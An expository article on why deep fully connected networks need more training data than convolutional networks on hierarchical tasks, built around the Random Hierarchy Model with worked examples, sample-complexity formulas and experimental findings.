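# How Much More Data Deep Fully Connected Networks Need than Convolutional Networks Matched to a Hierarchical Task

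## Sample complexity, and how convolutional and fully connected networks differ

A neural network is a function with many adjustable weights. Training starts with random weights and a set of labelled examples. An algorithm, nearly always some form of gradient descent, then repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error on those examples. The goal is for the network to do well on inputs it has not seen, and how well it does depends heavily on the number of training examples.

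Sample complexity also depends on how a network's units are connected. In a fully connected network (FCN), also known as a multilayer perceptron, every unit receives input from every unit in the layer before. In a convolutional network (CNN), a design long dominant in image recognition, each unit receives input from a small patch of the layer before, and the same weights are used at every position. On images, CNNs usually reach a given accuracy with much less data. Explaining how much less, and why, is harder than it looks because an FCN can compute everything that a CNN can.

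### Learning curves and sample complexity

A learning curve plots a network's test error, which is its error on fresh inputs from the same source as its training data, against the number of training examples, P. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (Favero, 2025) notes that for many tasks with high-dimensional inputs, this curve is close to a power law, with the error falling in proportion to P^(−β). A larger β means more efficient learning. Halving the error takes four times as much data when β = 1/2 and 1,024 times as much when β = 1/10.

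Sample complexity, written P*, is the smallest number of training examples at which a trained network's test error falls below a fixed threshold. The threshold is a convention. In *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023) set it at a tenth of the error of random guessing. With ten equally likely classes, a random guess is wrong 90% of the time, so the network's test error must fall below 9%.

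Proofs need a more careful definition of sample complexity, because the training set and initial weights are random and a single run may be lucky. Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient Than Fully-Connected Nets?*, require the error to be at most ε with probability 1 − δ. Lahoti, Karp and colleagues (2024), in *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks*, only require the error averaged over training sets and initial weights to be small enough. The number of samples needed under either definition bounds the number needed under the other, once the error threshold is adjusted.

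### How the need for data grows with the input

Let d be the input length, the number of symbols or pixels in one example. Two learners can differ in how much data they need at a given d and in how that need grows as d increases. Some invented numbers illustrate why this distinction matters.

| Examples needed | d = 8 | d = 16 | d = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100·d | 800 | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| 500·d | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 |
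| 100·d² | 6,400 | 25,600 | 102,400 |
| 100·2^d | 25,600 | 6,553,600 | about 430 billion |

Suppose one learner needs 100·d examples, where d is the input length. A learner that needs 500·d examples needs five times as many at every length. One that needs 100·d² examples needs d times as many, so the ratio is 8 at d = 8, 16 at d = 16 and 32 at d = 32. If a learner needs 100·2^d examples, the requirement grows exponentially, and doubling the input from 16 to 32 symbols makes the task infeasible. An experiment at a single length cannot distinguish these cases, because a ratio of 8 at d = 8 could be a constant factor or could be d.

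The learning curve has its own exponent, β, and changing β has a different effect from changing the exponent of d. Suppose the error is exactly P^(−β). With β = 1/2, an error of 0.1 takes 100 examples and an error of 0.01 takes 10,000. With β = 1/4, the same errors take 10,000 and 100 million. The gap in examples required widens as the target error shrinks, even at a fixed input length.

Exponential growth in d is called the curse of dimensionality. It typically arises when a learner can assume little more about its task than that similar inputs have similar outputs. Such a learner needs a training example close to every new input, but in d dimensions the typical distance between neighbouring examples shrinks only as P^(−1/d), where P is the number of training examples. Halving that distance takes 2^d times as many examples, which is 4 times as many on a flat surface and 256 times as many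 in eight dimensions. ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, has an effective dimension of roughly 50, according to an estimate that Cagnetta and colleagues cite. A generic task of that dimension would need roughly e^50 examples, well over 10^20, whereas ImageNet has about 10^7.

Networks still learn from ImageNet, so the task must have structure that a generic one lacks. Smoothness is an implausible explanation because, as Favero points out, the target function's number of derivatives would have to grow in proportion to d. Another possible explanation is that real data fill only a low-dimensional surface in the input space, but estimates of that surface's dimension for visual data still run to tens or hundreds, which limits how much this helps. The task may therefore have more specific structure, such as labels that depend on small groups of neighbouring inputs. A network's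 wiring can help or fail to help with structure of this kind.

### One layer, wired differently

In this example, the input has eight symbols, x₁ to x₈, each a single number to keep the counting simple. The layer above has four units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple nonlinear function σ to the sum, such as one that replaces negative values with zero.

In an FCN, the first unit computes σ(w₁₁x₁ + w₁₂x₂ + … + w₁₈x₈). Each of the other three units does the same with its own eight weights, so there are 4 × 8 = 32 weights in total.

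A locally connected network (LCN) restricts each unit to a small patch of the input, a property called locality. The first unit computes σ(a₁x₁ + b₁x₂), the second computes σ(a₂x₃ + b₂x₄), and so on. Each unit has two weights, and the layer has eight in total.

A CNN keeps the patches and adds weight sharing, which means it uses the same weights at every position. The first unit computes σ(ax₁ + bx₂), the second σ(ax₃ + bx₄), and the fourth σ(ax₇ + bx₈). The whole layer has two weights, a and b, which together form a filter. Real CNNs apply many filters to each patch, and their patches often overlap, but each filter still uses the same weights at every position.

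Lahoti and colleagues compare the networks on inputs of k patches with p numbers each, where the FCN has k²p weights, the LCN kp and the CNN p. Stacking layers adds to the difference. If each layer halves the length, three layers reduce eight symbols to four numbers, then two, then one, and together they have 42 weights in an FCN, 14 in an LCN and 6 in a CNN.

Locality and weight sharing reflect separate assumptions about the data. Locality helps if the useful patterns sit inside small patches, and weight sharing helps if a pattern that matters in one place also matters elsewhere. A CNN that has learned a pattern in x₁ and x₂ recognises it in x₇ and x₈ without further training, whereas an LCN has to learn it again from examples in which it occurs there. *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks* (Mori and Weber, 2026) describes this difference in terms of symmetry.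 Its CNN gives the same output when the whole input shifts by one position, while its LCN does so in general only if training has made all its filters equal.

### Why counting weights does not settle the matter

The CNN has fewer weights than the fully connected network (2 against 32), but this may not explain its advantage. Classical learning theory gives the explanation some support. Its typical guarantee, in Favero's summary, bounds the error on new data by the error on the training data plus a term C/P, where C measures how rich a family of functions the model can express. Common measures of C grow with the number of weights, so a network with many more weights than examples should do badly on new data. Yet modern networks routinely have many more weights than examples and still predict well when trained on real labels, even though they can also fit labels assigned entirely at random.

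The number of weights is a poor measure of how much data a network needs. *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch* (Neyshabur, 2020) calls it a very loose upper bound on capacity, but argues that the number of weights a type of network *needs* to fit a training set is a fair guide to how well that type generalises. For a class of networks with one hidden layer, *On the Sample Complexity of One Hidden Layer Networks* (Behboodi and Cesa, 2024) derives bounds on sample complexity that depend on the size of the filter weights and, for many choices of the activation function σ, not on the dimension. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) argues that long-standing theory can explain the success of overparameterised networks if it considers which solutions a model prefers as well as which ones it can express.

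There is a more basic difficulty with the comparison. Write out the weights of the CNN layer above as an FCN would store them, with one row for each unit and one column for each input:

```
a b 0 0 0 0 0 0
0 0 a b 0 0 0 0
0 0 0 0 a b 0 0
0 0 0 0 0 0 a b
```

This is a valid setting of the FCN's 32 weights, in which 24 are zero and the other eight repeat two values. In *Finding the Needle in the Haystack with Convolutions*, d'Ascoli, Sagun and colleagues (2019) converted every convolutional layer of a CNN this way and obtained a fully connected network that computes exactly the same function. They picture the possible CNNs as a flat slice through the much larger space of FCNs. In the eight-symbol example, the slice has two dimensions and the full space has 32.

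Li and colleagues pointed out that not every training algorithm makes FCNs need more data than CNNs. One possible algorithm trains a CNN inside the FCN by holding the unwanted weights at zero and keeping the others equal, so it needs no more examples than the CNN does. Any gap in data must therefore come from the training algorithm together with the distribution of the data, not from what the two architectures can express.

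Ordinary gradient descent starts an FCN from independent random weights, so the twenty-four weights are not zero at first, and only training on the examples can bring them to zero. Nothing in the starting point or the update rule marks x₂ as a closer neighbour of x₁ than x₇ is. If the eight positions are shuffled in the same way in every training and test example, the FCN will on average learn exactly as well as before. Li and colleagues went on to use symmetries of this kind to prove gaps in sample complexity. For the CNN, the same shuffle can remove its advantage or turn it into a handicap, because its patches then join symbols that may be unrelated.

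### Inductive bias

The two architectures differ in what is usually called inductive bias. The idea goes back to the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who defined it, as *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) quotes him, as any basis for choosing between generalisations other than consistency with the training examples. Every learner needs such a basis, because the examples alone never determine what to predict for a new input. In deep learning much of the bias is implicit, which in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) means that nobody designed the algorithm to have it.

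The simulation argument shows that inductive bias depends on the training algorithm as well as the architecture, though practitioners often speak as if it were a property of the architecture alone. Mori and Weber accordingly attribute it to the two together. The initial weights matter as well. In the experiments of *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (2025), starting from weights tuned by meta-learning (training on many related tasks) narrowed the differences between architectures and in some cases removed them.

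Wilson distinguishes between restricting the set of solutions and merely preferring some of them. A CNN's bias is largely a restriction. In the example, twenty-four weights are fixed at zero regardless of the training data. An FCN also has a bias, but it is a preference that arises from gradient descent and random initial weights, and it doesn't treat neighbouring inputs differently from distant ones.

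### Feature learning and lazy training

A network can learn in very different ways even when its architecture and training data are fixed. In the feature learning regime, the hidden layers change during training and build new representations of the data. In the lazy regime, the hidden layers barely change, but the network still fits its training examples.

That sounds paradoxical, but a wide network has so many weights that each one needs to move only slightly for the combined effect on the output to be large. And if every weight θ stays near its starting value θ₀, a straight-line approximation describes the output well:

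f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + (θ − θ₀) · ∇f(x; θ₀)

Here ∇f(x; θ₀) lists how sensitive the output is to each weight at the start of training. These sensitivities act as fixed features of the input x, and training only changes how they are combined. The result is a kernel method, which predicts the output for a new input from a weighted sum of its similarities to the training examples, as measured by a fixed kernel. Architecture still matters in this regime because a CNN and an FCN have different kernels, but neither can adapt its kernel to the data.

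Which regime a network falls into depends largely on the scale of its output. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, illustrate this by training a network of 200 hidden units to imitate one with three. When the output is multiplied by 0.1, the weights must move far to have any effect, and they cluster around the directions of the three target units. When it is multiplied by 30, the weights hardly move, although the training error still falls. Karkada (2024), in *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes*, describes the two regimes as the ends of a single spectrum for very wide networks. At the lazy end, the activity of each unit in a hidden layer of n units changes by roughly 1/√n, which is a hundredth for n = 10,000. At the rich end, the change does not shrink as the layer gets wider.

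The choice of training regime directly affects sample complexity. Simon and colleagues observe that the straight-line approximation often overestimates how much data a network needs because it leaves out feature learning. However, they also cite evidence that the fine-tuning of language models stays close to this approximation, so it is relevant beyond theory. A figure for how many examples an FCN or a CNN needs is therefore incomplete without the regime in which the network was trained.

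## The Random Hierarchy Model: a task with a known hierarchy

Measuring how much a network gains from connections that match its task requires knowing the task's structure. Nobody can write down the rules that make a photograph a picture of a dog, so we can't tell how closely a CNN's patches follow them. Cagnetta and colleagues therefore invented a family of tasks, the Random Hierarchy Model (RHM), introduced in 2023 and published in *Physical Review X* in 2024. An input is a string of symbols, and a hierarchy of random rules links it to its label. The experimenter knows every rule and can change the task's size.

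The Random Hierarchy Model (RHM) is based on context-free grammars, which come from linguistics and build sentences using rules that replace one symbol with several. In *Towards a theory of representation learning for hierarchically compositional data*, Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues illustrate this with the sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". It splits into a noun phrase and a verb phrase, the noun phrase splits into an adjective and a shorter noun phrase, and so on down to the words. In the RHM, the symbols have no meaning and the rules are random. The network receives only the bottom row of the tree and has to predict the symbol at the top.

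### How to build a task

An RHM task has n_c classes and, below them, L vocabularies of v symbols each. The input consists of symbols from the lowest vocabulary, and the symbols from the other vocabularies are hidden from the network.

Every class has m rules, each of which replaces it with a group of s symbols from the highest vocabulary. Every symbol in that vocabulary also has m rules, each of which replaces it with a group of s symbols from the vocabulary below. This continues for L levels of rules in all.

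To produce an example, the experimenter picks a class at random and applies one of its m equally likely rules. The experimenter then expands each resulting symbol in the same way, independently of the others, until only symbols from the lowest vocabulary remain. Each level multiplies the string's length by s, so after L levels the input length is d = s^L.

The experimenter draws the rules at random once, at the start, and all training and test examples of a task share them. *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* (2026) describes drawing the rules for one level by choosing v·m different groups from the v^s possible ones and assigning m to each of the v parent symbols, so that no group has two parents. This requires m·v ≤ v^s, or m ≤ v^(s−1). At the top level, where the parents are the n_c classes, the condition is n_c·m ≤ v^s.

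Each group has only one parent, so someone who knows the rules can work upwards from any input to its label without guessing. Perfect accuracy is therefore possible, and a network's errors on an RHM task come from what it has failed to learn, not from defects in the data.

### Two inputs by hand

The following rules define a very small task with two classes, two levels, three symbols in each vocabulary, two rules per symbol and groups of two (n_c = 2, L = 2, v = 3, m = 2, s = 2).

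| Parent | First rule | Second rule |
|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | A B | C A |
| Class 2 | B B | A C |
| A | a b | c c |
| B | b a | a c |
| C | b b | c a |

The second rule for class 1 gives C A. Replacing C with b b and A with a b then produces the input b b a b. Class 2 can give A C, and replacing A with c c and C with b b produces the input c c b b.

Working back up from an input to its class is just as easy. In c c b b, the pair c c can only come from A and the pair b b only from C. The pair A C belongs to class 2.

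The pairs a b and c c both come from A, which makes them synonyms. Swapping one for the other never changes the label, so a b b b is also in class 2. Higher levels have synonyms too, such as A B and C A, which both come from class 1. A network that treats synonyms alike can replace each pair with a single symbol, halving the string's length, and then repeat the process on the shorter string.

### How many inputs there are

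The number of possible inputs follows from counting choices. The class offers m choices of rule. Each of the s symbols it produces offers m more, which makes m^s combinations, and the s² symbols below them offer m^(s²). With L levels, each class has

m · m^s · m^(s²) · … · m^(s^(L−1)) = m^((d−1)/(s−1))

inputs, because 1 + s + … + s^(L−1) = (s^L − 1)/(s − 1). Different choices always lead to different strings, since no group has two parents. The total over all classes is therefore

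P_max = n_c · m^((d−1)/(s−1)).

The small task above has 2 · 2³ = 16 inputs. But d is in the exponent, so the number soon becomes enormous.

From here on, the example is a somewhat larger task with groups of two, three levels, eight classes, eight symbols per vocabulary and eight rules per symbol (s = 2, L = 3, n_c = v = m = 8). Each input has d = 8 symbols, and there are 8 · 8⁷ = 8⁸ = 16,777,216 inputs in total. A network receives each symbol as eight numbers, seven zeros and a one whose position identifies the symbol, so each input is 64 numbers.

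Only 192 rules, 64 per level, determine the labels of all 16.8 million inputs. Guessing the rules is infeasible because there are about 10⁵² ways to assign 64 pairs to eight parents at a single level. Memorising the inputs would take millions of examples, but a network might be able to infer the rules from far fewer.

In the running example, m has its largest permitted value, v^(s−1) = 8, so all 64 pairs have a parent. *Sampling Data with Chains of Forward-Backward Diffusion Steps* (2026) uses f for the fraction of possible groups that the rules use. In the running example f = 1, and every string of eight symbols is a valid input. In the small task, the lowest rules use only six of the nine pairs, so f = 2/3 at that level. Cagnetta and Wyart (2024), in *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, note that the symbols of an input are uncorrelated when m = v^(s−1). Unlabelled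 inputs from the running example are therefore random strings, and a network can learn about the hierarchy only from the labels.

### The shape of the task and the shape of a CNN

Let g₁ be the function that maps a pair of input symbols to its parent, and let g₂ and g₃ do the same one and two levels up. The label in the running example is then

g₃( g₂( g₁(x₁, x₂), g₁(x₃, x₄) ), g₂( g₁(x₅, x₆), g₁(x₇, x₈) ) ).

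Each function takes only two neighbouring symbols as input, and g₁ is the same in all four places it occurs, so locality and weight sharing are correct assumptions about this task. A matched network has non-overlapping patches of s symbols and one layer for each level of rules, so its first layer can compute g₁, its second g₂ and its third g₃. Cagnetta and colleagues found that such a network needs about n_c·m^L examples. An FCN has to learn from the examples which symbols belong together.

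The RHM therefore favours CNNs by design. Experiments on it can show how much correct assumptions help, but not whether those assumptions hold for photographs or text.

### Why single groups are informative about the label

A network that starts with no information about the rules needs a clue, and the random draw provides one. In the small task, the first pair of an input is already quite informative.

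| First pair of the input | Parent | Inputs in class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| a b or c c | A | 50% |
| b a or a c | B | 0% |
| b b or c a | C | 100% |

This property comes from the random draw of the rules, which happened to put C on the left only in class 1 and B on the left only in class 2. Synonyms have identical percentages because a pair affects the label only through its parent. A learner could therefore discover that b b and c a are synonyms by counting how often each occurs with each label, without ever seeing the symbol C.

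In larger tasks the clues are weaker, but they arise in the same way. In the running example, each of the eight classes has eight pairs, and a given symbol stands on the left in one of them on average. Cagnetta and colleagues show that the actual number follows a hypergeometric distribution, which describes drawing cards without putting them back. Here, the symbol has a 32% chance of never standing on the left in a given class, a 42% chance of doing so once and a 26% chance of doing so at least twice. Some symbols are therefore more common on the left in some classes than in others. Every group that descends from them inherits part of this imbalance, which gets weaker with each further level because that level averages over more choices.

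The imbalance is essential, because even a matched network could not learn the task efficiently when Cagnetta and colleagues chose rules that spread every group evenly over the classes. Whether the rules are literally random matters less. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (Ren, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) treats the rules as fixed and requires only that they have certain properties typical of random rules.

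### Why smoothness and low dimension do not help

Smoothness and low-dimensional data are doubtful explanations of how networks escape the curse of dimensionality on real images, and neither applies in the running example. Changing one symbol of any input turns one pair into another, and only seven of the 63 other pairs are synonyms of the original. Averaged over random rules, the parent therefore changes with probability 56/63, or 8/9. If it does, one symbol of the pair at the next level has changed, and the same probability applies there and again at the top. The label therefore changes with probability (8/9)³, about 70%, so even the closest neighbours of an input usually belong to a different class.

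A learner can't exploit low dimension either, because the inputs of the running example fill the whole space of eight-symbol strings. A learner might also escape the curse when the label depends on only a few of the inputs, or on a few weighted sums of them. Here the 70% figure holds for each of the eight positions, so a learner can't safely ignore any of them.

Cagnetta and colleagues also want a task without these properties because simpler methods can already exploit them. Kernel methods can exploit smoothness and low dimension, and a network with one hidden layer can find a few relevant directions. A task that was easy for one of these reasons would not explain why deep networks do better than simpler methods. The simplest form of locality, where the output is a sum of separate contributions from each patch, is also too weak, because distant patches cannot interact. In the RHM, how one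 half of the input affects the class depends on the other half. For example, in the small task, an input that starts with a b is in class 1 if the second pair comes from B and in class 2 if it comes from C.

### Forerunners

The idea of explaining deep learning with tree-like data predates the RHM. Mossel (2016), in *Deep Learning and Hierarchical Generative Models*, adapted models of evolution in which each leaf of the tree is a whole object, such as an animal with its DNA sequence, and the task is to label the leaves. In the RHM, the leaves are instead the positions within a single input. Mossel proved that algorithms limited to simple statistics of the labelled data can fail at tasks that an efficient algorithm without that limit solves, but the proof does not cover networks trained by gradient descent.

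Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2018), in *A Provably Correct Algorithm for Deep Learning that Actually Works*, came much closer to the RHM. They generated images level by level, replacing each pixel of a coarse image with a patch drawn uniformly from a set specific to that pixel's value. The sets are equal in size and do not overlap, which is equivalent to having m rules per symbol and one parent per group. They proved that an algorithm that alternates gradient descent with clustering can learn such data, provided that the patches are suitably informative about the label. Cagnetta and colleagues added the random draw of the rules, which makes it possible to calculate the typical strength of the clues and, from that, the number of examples a network should need.

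### What the model leaves out

Real sentences do not all have the same tree. In *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics*, Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart (2026) call the fixed tree a central limitation of earlier work and let each symbol expand into either two or three others. With three levels, a string can then have 8 to 27 symbols, and the learner has to work out where one group ends and the next begins. Strings can also be ambiguous again, as in their small example grammar, where "efdef" has two valid trees with different labels. CNNs and transformers (the architecture behind most language models) still learned these tasks, and the data they needed grew only as a power of the number of rules and symbols, as Parley and colleagues had predicted. Evidently, networks can learn hierarchical tasks without a fixed tree.

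Real words also differ greatly in frequency, whereas the RHM uses all rules equally often. Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025), in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, made the frequency of the k-th most common rule at one level proportional to k^(−(1+a)), similar to word frequencies in text. When rules are equally frequent, a network's error drops rather abruptly once the number of examples, P, is large enough, but when they are not, the error eventually falls as P^(−a/(1+a)) because rare rules take longer to learn. The hierarchy still determines how many examples are needed before this slow decline begins. Sample complexity depends more on the chosen error threshold for such data, so a single figure for it is less informative.

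The RHM has no noise, and Cagnetta and colleagues left the study of errors in the rules to later work. Every symbol in an input matters, unlike most pixels in a photograph, though *How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data* (2024) introduced a sparse variant.

It is still unclear how well any such tree describes real data. Das, Cagnetta and colleagues (2026) consider the question underexplored for language. In *What's in a Tree?*, they trained tree-shaped models on a collection of simple synthetic stories. Unlike the RHM, these models learn their hidden features from the text. They predicted the next token (a word or piece of a word) about as well as possible for windows of up to roughly eight tokens, but fell behind deep transformers on longer ones. The evidence that a simple tree captures the structure of text is therefore good only over short distances so far, though Das and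 colleagues caution that better training might close the gap.

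## How many examples a matched convolutional network needs

Cagnetta and colleagues trained matched CNNs on many RHM tasks and found that the number of examples they need follows P* ≈ n_c·m^L. For the running example, this gives 8 · 8³ = 4,096 examples, out of 16.8 million possible inputs. A short calculation of how much data is needed to distinguish the useful differences between groups from random fluctuations gives the same formula.

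### The network and its training

Each hidden layer of a matched network shortens the string by a factor of s, so after L of them only one position remains. A final linear layer, the readout, turns the values at that position into one score per class, so the network has L + 1 layers in total.

Each hidden layer applies H filters at every position. Cagnetta and colleagues set H to between four and eight times v^s (256 to 512 filters in the running example) and found that wider networks did no better. Every network was large enough to fit its training set, so its errors came from having too few examples rather than too few weights. They also divided the readout by H instead of the usual √H. The smaller output keeps even very wide networks in the feature learning regime.

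For each run they drew new rules, new initial weights and P different training inputs. They trained with stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights after every small batch of examples (here 128), and stopped when the training loss fell to 0.001. They then tested how well the network classified up to 20,000 inputs from outside its training set. Every reported figure is an average over ten such runs, so it describes typical rules.

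### The measured law

With too few examples, the networks do little better than guessing. Around a certain training set size, the error drops steeply towards zero, so the number of examples needed depends little on the exact error threshold. Cagnetta and colleagues used their usual threshold of one tenth of the guessing error, or 8.75% for eight classes.

The experiments first varied the depth L and a shared value of v, m and n_c, then set m below v, and finally varied only the number of classes in a two-level task with v = 256 and m = 23. The formula n_c·m^L fitted all three sets of results. In the third set, it gives 23² = 529 examples per class, regardless of the number of classes. The vocabulary size v has no effect of its own. All these tasks used groups of two symbols, so the experiments test the effect of group size on P* less thoroughly than the effects of m, n_c and L.

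Since d = s^L, the factor m^L equals d^(ln m/ln s), a power of the input length. In the running example the exponent is ln 8/ln 2 = 3, so P* = 8·d³. In the next table, s = 2 and n_c = v = m = 8 throughout, and only the number of levels changes.

| Levels L | Input length d | n_c·m^L | Possible inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 512 | 4,096 |
| 3 | 8 | 4,096 | 16.8 million |
| 4 | 16 | 32,768 | about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ |

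Doubling the input length multiplies the number of training examples needed by eight, but it squares the number of possible inputs. A matched CNN therefore avoids the curse of dimensionality on this task. The exponent can still be large, because it grows with m. With 16 rules per symbol instead of eight, P* would grow as d⁴.

*Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* (Petrini, 2023) estimates the minimum number of examples needed by a learner that knows how the RHM works and can search through every possible set of rules. When the rules use all possible groups, that minimum is about L·v^s, or 192 in the running example. The matched CNN needs 4,096, about twenty times as many, and the gap widens with depth because L·v^s grows only in proportion to L. Nobody could carry out the search, so the minimum measures how much information the examples contain, not what a practical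 algorithm could achieve.

### Signal and noise

The formula follows from comparing two quantities. Among all inputs with a given group in one patch (say, the first two symbols of the input), the share belonging to a given class averages 1/n_c, which is 12.5% in the running example. The random rules push this share above or below the average. Cagnetta and colleagues call the typical size of these deviations, relative to the average, the signal.

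To estimate the signal, count the routes from the class down to the patch. There is a choice of m rules at each of the L levels, which makes m^L equally likely routes, and these end in m·v possible groups. On average, then, m^L/(m·v) routes lead to each group. If the routes ended in random groups independently of one another, the actual number for a group would differ from this average by about the square root of the average. The relative deviation is therefore

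signal ≈ (m^L/(m·v))^(−1/2).

In the running example, 512 routes lead to 64 pairs, an average of eight routes per pair. The typical deviation is √8, about 35% of that average. A pair in the first patch therefore typically changes a class's share from 12.5% to roughly 8% or 17%.

A learner has to estimate these shares from P examples, of which only P/(n_c·m·v) on average belong to the class and also have the given group in the patch. A count of that size has a random error of about its own square root, so

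noise ≈ (P/(n_c·m·v))^(−1/2).

| Training examples P | Average count per class and pair | Noise | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1 | 100% | 35% |
| 4,096 | 8 | 35% | 35% |
| 32,768 | 64 | 12.5% | 35% |

With 512 examples, random error hides the differences between pairs, but with 32,768 the differences are clear. The error and the differences are equal in size when m^L/(m·v) = P/(n_c·m·v), which simplifies to P = n_c·m^L. The vocabulary size has no effect because m·v cancels. A larger vocabulary spreads the routes over more groups, which strengthens the signal, but it also spreads the training examples over more groups.

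The routes are not really independent. Cagnetta and colleagues also calculated the full variances and got the same formula for large m and n_c. The formula is less accurate when these values are small. In the running example, using the full variances moves the balance point from 4,096 to about 5,200. The formula is best used to estimate the requirement's order of magnitude and how it grows.

Each extra level of depth multiplies the number of routes by m, which weakens the signal by a factor of √m. Noise falls only as 1/√P, so compensating takes m times as many examples. *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* states the general principle that each rule between a group and the prediction target that the learner has not yet worked out multiplies the number of examples needed by m.

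The lowest rules are the hardest to learn because they are the furthest from the label. Once a network has learned them, it can treat each patch as a single symbol, and the next rules up require only n_c·m^(L−1) examples. The training set is already larger than that, so the upper levels need no further data and the learning curve drops steeply.

In later work on rules with unequal frequencies, Cagnetta and colleagues put this explanation to a harder test. They calculated a separate threshold for each of the lowest-level rules. If n_c = v and a symbol uses a particular rule with probability f, learning that rule takes about v·m^(L−1)/f examples. When the rules are equally frequent, f = 1/m and this reduces to the original formula. With the sizes of the running example, a rule that its symbol uses one time in eight would need 4,096 examples, and one that it uses one time in eighty would need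 40,960. They used these thresholds to predict whole learning curves, and CNNs trained on two-level tasks followed the predictions closely. Agreement along an entire curve is stronger evidence than agreement at one threshold, and it suggests that a network's progress depends on which groups are common enough for their signal to be detectable.

### One gradient step merges synonyms

A detectable signal helps only if gradient descent picks it up. Cagnetta and colleagues showed how this can happen in a simplified network that has one hidden layer and receives only the first patch. Each possible group has its own input coordinate. All hidden weights start at 1, and the readout weights are random and stay fixed. With very many hidden units, their contributions cancel at the start, so the network initially gives every class the same probability.

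One step of gradient descent then changes the response of hidden unit h to a group μ in proportion to

Σ_α a_(h,α) · [ N(μ, α)/P − N(μ)/(n_c·P) ].

The sum runs over the classes α, and a_(h,α) is the readout weight from unit h to class α. N(μ, α) is the number of training examples of class α with μ in the patch, and N(μ) is the total across all classes. The bracket is therefore the excess of μ in class α over an even split between the classes. The gradient step amounts to counting how often each group occurs with each label and combining the counts with random weights.

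The small task from the previous section has only two classes and 16 inputs, so we can work through it. Suppose that the training set contains all 16 inputs and that one hidden unit has readout weights of 1.2 for class 1 and −0.4 for class 2.

| First pair | Parent | Excess in class 1 | Excess in class 2 | Change in response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a b or c c | A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b a or a c | B | −1/16 | +1/16 | −0.1 |
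| b b or c a | C | +1/16 | −1/16 | +0.1 |

All six pairs started with the same response, and after one step they have three different ones, one for each hidden symbol.

With fewer examples, chance makes the counts of synonyms differ, so the responses to them scatter. These responses cluster only when the scatter is smaller than the gaps between different parents, which again requires about n_c·m^L examples. Cagnetta and colleagues confirmed this in simulations with different values of L, v and n_c. They estimate that sharing the weights across all patches would not change the threshold.

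### Synonym sensitivity in fully trained networks

The one-step calculation covers a single patch and a single layer. To find out whether deep networks also merge synonyms, Cagnetta and colleagues took trained matched CNNs and replaced all the groups at one level of an input's hierarchy with randomly chosen synonyms. They then measured how far the activity of a hidden layer moved:

S_(k,l) = ⟨‖f_k(x) − f_k(x′)‖²⟩ / ⟨‖f_k(x) − f_k(y)‖²⟩.

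Here f_k(x) is the activity of layer k for input x, x′ is the same input after the exchange of synonyms at level l, and y is an unrelated input. The angle brackets denote averages. This ratio, the synonym sensitivity, is 0 when exchanging synonyms has no effect on the layer's activity and 1 when it changes the activity as much as switching to an unrelated input would.

The second hidden layer's sensitivity to synonyms in the input is near 1 for small training sets and falls towards 0 as P grows. It falls at different training set sizes for different tasks, but when Cagnetta and colleagues divided P by n_c·m^L, the curves lay on top of one another. They also measured the sensitivity of every layer in a task with the same parameters as the running example. Sensitivity to synonyms at all levels of the hierarchy fell at the same training set size, along with the test error. This fits the idea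 that learning the upper levels takes no further data once the network has learned the lowest-level rules.

The network becomes insensitive to synonyms in the input from the second layer on, and Petrini uses a small example to explain why the first layer generally can't achieve this. Suppose the pairs a b, a a and b a are synonyms and b b is not. A unit in the first layer starts from a weighted sum. If the sum is the same for a b and a a, then a and b have equal weights in the second place. If it is also the same for a a and b a, they have equal weights in the first place. The sum for b b is then the same too, so the unit responds to b b just as it does to the synonyms.

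Two layers can solve the problem. The first can have one unit for each possible pair (64 in the running example), and the second can give equal weights to the units whose pairs are synonyms. Applying one level of rules therefore takes a hidden layer plus the weighted sum at the start of the next layer. For the topmost rules, that weighted sum is the readout.

These measurements show that networks merge synonyms at the training set size where they learn the task. They do not by themselves show that merging lowers the error, since both could depend on something else that changes at that size. The case for a causal link combines these measurements with the one-step calculation and the failure of matched networks on tasks that have no such signal.

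### Clustering needs fewer examples

Other methods can learn the same tasks from less data. The calculation above uses one class at a time, but a learner could compare two groups on all n_c label frequencies, one per class, by adding up the squared differences. The contribution from true differences grows in proportion to n_c, while the random fluctuations of the sum grow only as √n_c. The number of examples needed to recognise synonyms therefore falls by a factor of √n_c, to about √n_c·m^L, or roughly 1,450 instead of 4,096 in the running example.

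Cagnetta and colleagues turned this idea into a training algorithm for the case where the rules use all possible groups. The algorithm takes one gradient step on the first layer, then clusters the resulting responses with k-means. Each cluster stands for one hidden symbol and becomes a separate input coordinate for the next layer, where the procedure repeats. In tests with three levels and n_c = m = v, dividing P by v^(L+1/2), as the clustering estimate predicts, lined up the error curves for different v better than dividing it by v^(L+1), the requirement for ordinary training.

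Training all layers of a matched CNN together is thus not the way to learn an RHM task from the fewest examples, even though the network's connectivity is ideal. Clustering needs fewer, but the reduction is limited. As Petrini points out, the factor m^L stays the same, so the number of examples needed grows with input length as before. In their original study, Cagnetta and colleagues left open whether ordinary training of all layers at once could match clustering.

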